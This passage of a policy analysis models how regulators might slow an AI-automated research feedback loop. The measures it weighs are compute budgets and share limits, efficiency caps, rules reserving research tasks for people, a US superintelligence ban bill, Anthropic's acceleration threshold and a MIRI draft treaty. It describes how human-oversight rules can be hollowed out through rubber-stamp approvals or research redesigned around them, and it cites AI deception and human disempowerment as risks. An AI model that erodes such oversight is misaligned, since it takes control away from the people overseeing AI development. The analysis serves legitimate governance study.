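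Under a lifetime budget of operations, a company can make more progress by working slowly, because fewer AI researchers working at once duplicate less of one another's work. Suppose AI does all the research, and a company has 40% of the operations that ten doublings would take at full speed. It would run out after about three doublings at full speed, but could complete all ten in 4.8 years at a tenth of that speed. A somewhat larger budget would not restrict the company at all, because with r at 1.2, each doubling uses fewer operations than the last. According to the equation, an infinite number of doublings takes only twice as many operations as the first ten. A regulator would therefore have to know r quite well to choose a useful lifetime budget.

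A limit on the share of a company's computing that goes to AI research would be simpler to state, but it would allow more research computing whenever the company bought chips. On the figures given earlier, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it (74%) on research and training. A 25% limit would have cut that to about a third. OpenAI's spending on computing now triples each year, so it could have made up the loss within about a year. In the table, the tenth doubling takes as little time under a share limit as with no limit, although the no-limit case assumes no new chips.

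A share limit does prevent a company from suddenly taking chips from its customers at the start of a takeoff and giving them all to its AI researchers. That move could multiply its research labour within days. With a fixed share, the company would have to build more data centres to get the same increase.

### Holding back efficiency

Tadepalli argues that a policymaker who wants to slow AI should focus on efficiency before capability. Since his central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, lowering them by about 6% would rule out an explosion in his model, however fast capability improved. His estimate for capability returns is 3.45, so a regulator would have to lower those by 71% to get the same result.

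The 6% cut would slow progress only slightly if research effort kept growing at its past rate, with efficiency improving about 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. But the 6% figure depends on an estimate that Tadepalli says is uncertain. If efficiency returns are 2.52, the top of his 95% interval, the necessary cut is 60%.

Lowering returns to exactly 1 would rule out an explosion, because progress would stop accelerating, but it would continue at roughly the pace it had already reached. In the example, lowering returns from 1.07 to 1 lengthens the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, from 18.5 months to 21. The extra two and a half months would probably not be enough for an unprepared society to get ready.

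A limit on the yearly gain would be much stronger than a limit on returns. If efficiency could rise only 2.4-fold a year, a thousandfold gain would take eight years, no matter how many AI researchers a company had. It would also be far more intrusive once a takeoff began, because it would have to hold back software that could otherwise improve 64-fold or more in a year.

A regulator would probably struggle to enforce either version directly. An efficiency gain is often an idea or a few lines of code, and a company can use it internally without telling anyone. An agency could refuse to license a model that had improved too much on the fixed tests described earlier, but companies would have the same reason to hide their gains. The agency would also have to limit improvements in the quality of work as well as reductions in its cost, because Tadepalli counts both as efficiency, even when a model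 chooses research directions better than any person. The same improvements make AI cheaper for hospitals and schools, so the limit would also keep their costs higher.

The most practical substitute is to let efficiency rise and cut inference compute to compensate, as in the tightening schedule described earlier. The regulator would still need to measure efficiency, but it could enforce the resulting limit by counting chips rather than trying to control ideas.

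### Work reserved for people

Tadepalli's model also gives a way to estimate what a human-task requirement would do. If AI may do a share α of research tasks, research capacity can't exceed

R_max = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the capacity of the human team working alone and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At his central value of 0.61, the exponent is about 2.56. Reserving half of the tasks for people then holds research capacity below 2^2.56, or about 5.9 times the human-only level. Reserving a fifth holds it below about 62 times. With λ at 0.6, these ceilings limit progress to about 3 and 12 times the human pace.

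| Share of tasks reserved | Ceiling if σ is 0 | Ceiling if σ is 0.61 | Ceiling if σ is 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times the human level | 5.9 | 59 |
| A fifth | 5 | 62 | 13,000 |
| A tenth | 10 | 370 | 760,000 |

Tadepalli's range for σ runs from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, even a fairly demanding rule would hardly restrain a company, so the rule's effect depends heavily on σ, which is unmeasured.

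Better software steadily loosens a fixed inference cap, but it does not raise the ceiling set by reserving tasks for humans, because no number of AI researchers can do that work. The inference cap mainly slows the start of the takeoff, while reserving tasks mainly slows the later stages. The inference cut in the table nearly triples the length of the first doubling but still lets the tenth pass in 4.4 months. Reserving a fifth of the tasks changes the first doubling by only a few days but stretches the tenth to a year and a half. If the most dangerous systems come last, a human-task rule gives people time when they need it most. The two measures would work well together, because the inference cap adds time to prepare at the start, when the human-task rule adds almost none.

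How much this limit slows the loop depends on whether people do the reserved tasks themselves. Suppose the law requires only approval, and a person spends eight minutes approving work that would have taken them eight hours to do. Human labour on the reserved tasks then goes 60 times as far, and the ceiling with half of all tasks reserved rises from 5.9 to about 350. If the approver clicks a button without reading anything, there is no ceiling. Agents already produce a lot of work to review. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, so a researcher who did nothing but check their work would have about 1.4 hours for each agent-workday.

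AI could also weaken the rule without anyone breaking it. A person who chooses the next experiment from an AI's shortlist is still doing the reserved task, but much faster. A company might redesign its research so that it rarely needs the reserved tasks. Regulators would have to reserve tasks that the research can't avoid, such as deciding which training runs to start, and send auditors to check how long people spend on them.

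The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a human bottleneck to remain in any case. He thinks AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but the work between tasks is hard to formalise and will stay with people. In his view this is good for safety, because people can keep control without checking every task if the overall process has enough points of oversight. A human-task rule would be a small burden on companies if he is right about the bottleneck, and if he is wrong it would preserve oversight that they would otherwise have a strong incentive to drop.

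### Bans in the United States

A complete ban on AI research labour would remove the feedback, because better software would no longer enlarge the research workforce. It would also take away labour that companies already rely on. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 statement that its systems routinely complete research and development tasks that would take staff days.

The broadest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would ban such systems permanently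 and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would later require developers to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it publicly. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions.

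Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's list of six characteristics. The first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, bears directly on the feedback loop. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with that capacity, even inside a company. This test does not depend on computing power, so better software would not weaken it as it weakens an inference cap.

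The drawback is that the test concerns what a system could do, whatever its owner uses it for, so a bank's coding assistant might be illegal because it could also speed up AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors described today's models in their press release as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. It would also punish reckless violations, not just intentional ones, which matters more when it is unclear what the bill prohibits. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports regulation, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

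Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature, and he has resisted calls for more oversight.

Casar has since called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he said the bill would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

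One possible definition is a process that runs from start to finish without people. Narayanan considers this kind of closed loop a more tractable target for regulation than computing thresholds. A ban defined this way would not cover ordinary coding assistants. But a company could comply by keeping people in a small part of the process, which might slow the loop very little. Under Tadepalli's formula, if people did 1% of the tasks, the ceiling on research capacity would still be about 134,000 times the human-only level. A narrow ban would have to set a minimum share of the work for people to slow the loop much.

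Another option is to define the ban by results. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic agreed that it had, but based this on what it expected from future models.

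A threshold based on results avoids arguments about what counts as autonomous, but it would be hard to use in court. METR's interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could have been on either side of the line. By the time the evidence was clear, the acceleration would already be under way.

### A draft treaty that limits both chips and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose limiting both computing and research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join over time.

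The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP and is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

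The draft still allows people to run existing models, which is the activity an inference rate cap would restrict. Inspectors would have to tell this permitted inference apart from new training, at first through continuous physical access to the chips. On the earlier central assumptions, even 16 unmonitored H100s could run 1,600 efficient AI researchers, though with today's agents they would run about two at most.

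The training limit alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms would keep making models at the limit more capable. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue were possible on eight H100s, which the agreement would leave unmonitored. The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and chip monitoring. In the growth equation, this ban reduces research effort, whether by people or AIs.

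A research ban is harder to verify than a chip limit, since a few people can develop an idea in private and test it on a small machine. It also restricts what scientists may study, and Scher and colleagues expect that the list of forbidden topics in their draft agreement may have to grow. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Inspections could also leak secrets. They think avoiding extinction justifies these drawbacks, a judgement that depends on how likely extinction is. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

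### When one developer is free of the limit

All of these measures are weaker if they cover only some developers, because the pace of a single capable developer left out can then determine when dangerous systems arrive. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

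In the example, an uncapped leader completes ten doublings in 15 months, and cutting its inference compute tenfold lengthens this to 56 months. If an uncapped rival with the same resources starts six months after the leader, it finishes 21 months after the leader started, before the capped leader does. The cap then delays the first completion of ten doublings by six months instead of 41.

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object for this reason to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. Export controls could help a lot, because a rival with fewer chips runs fewer AI researchers. If the rival had a third of the leader's inference compute, it would need 29 months for the ten doublings and would finish 35 months after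 the leader's starting date. The cap would then gain 20 months. But capped companies would have chips they couldn't fully use, and the rival would be eager to buy them.
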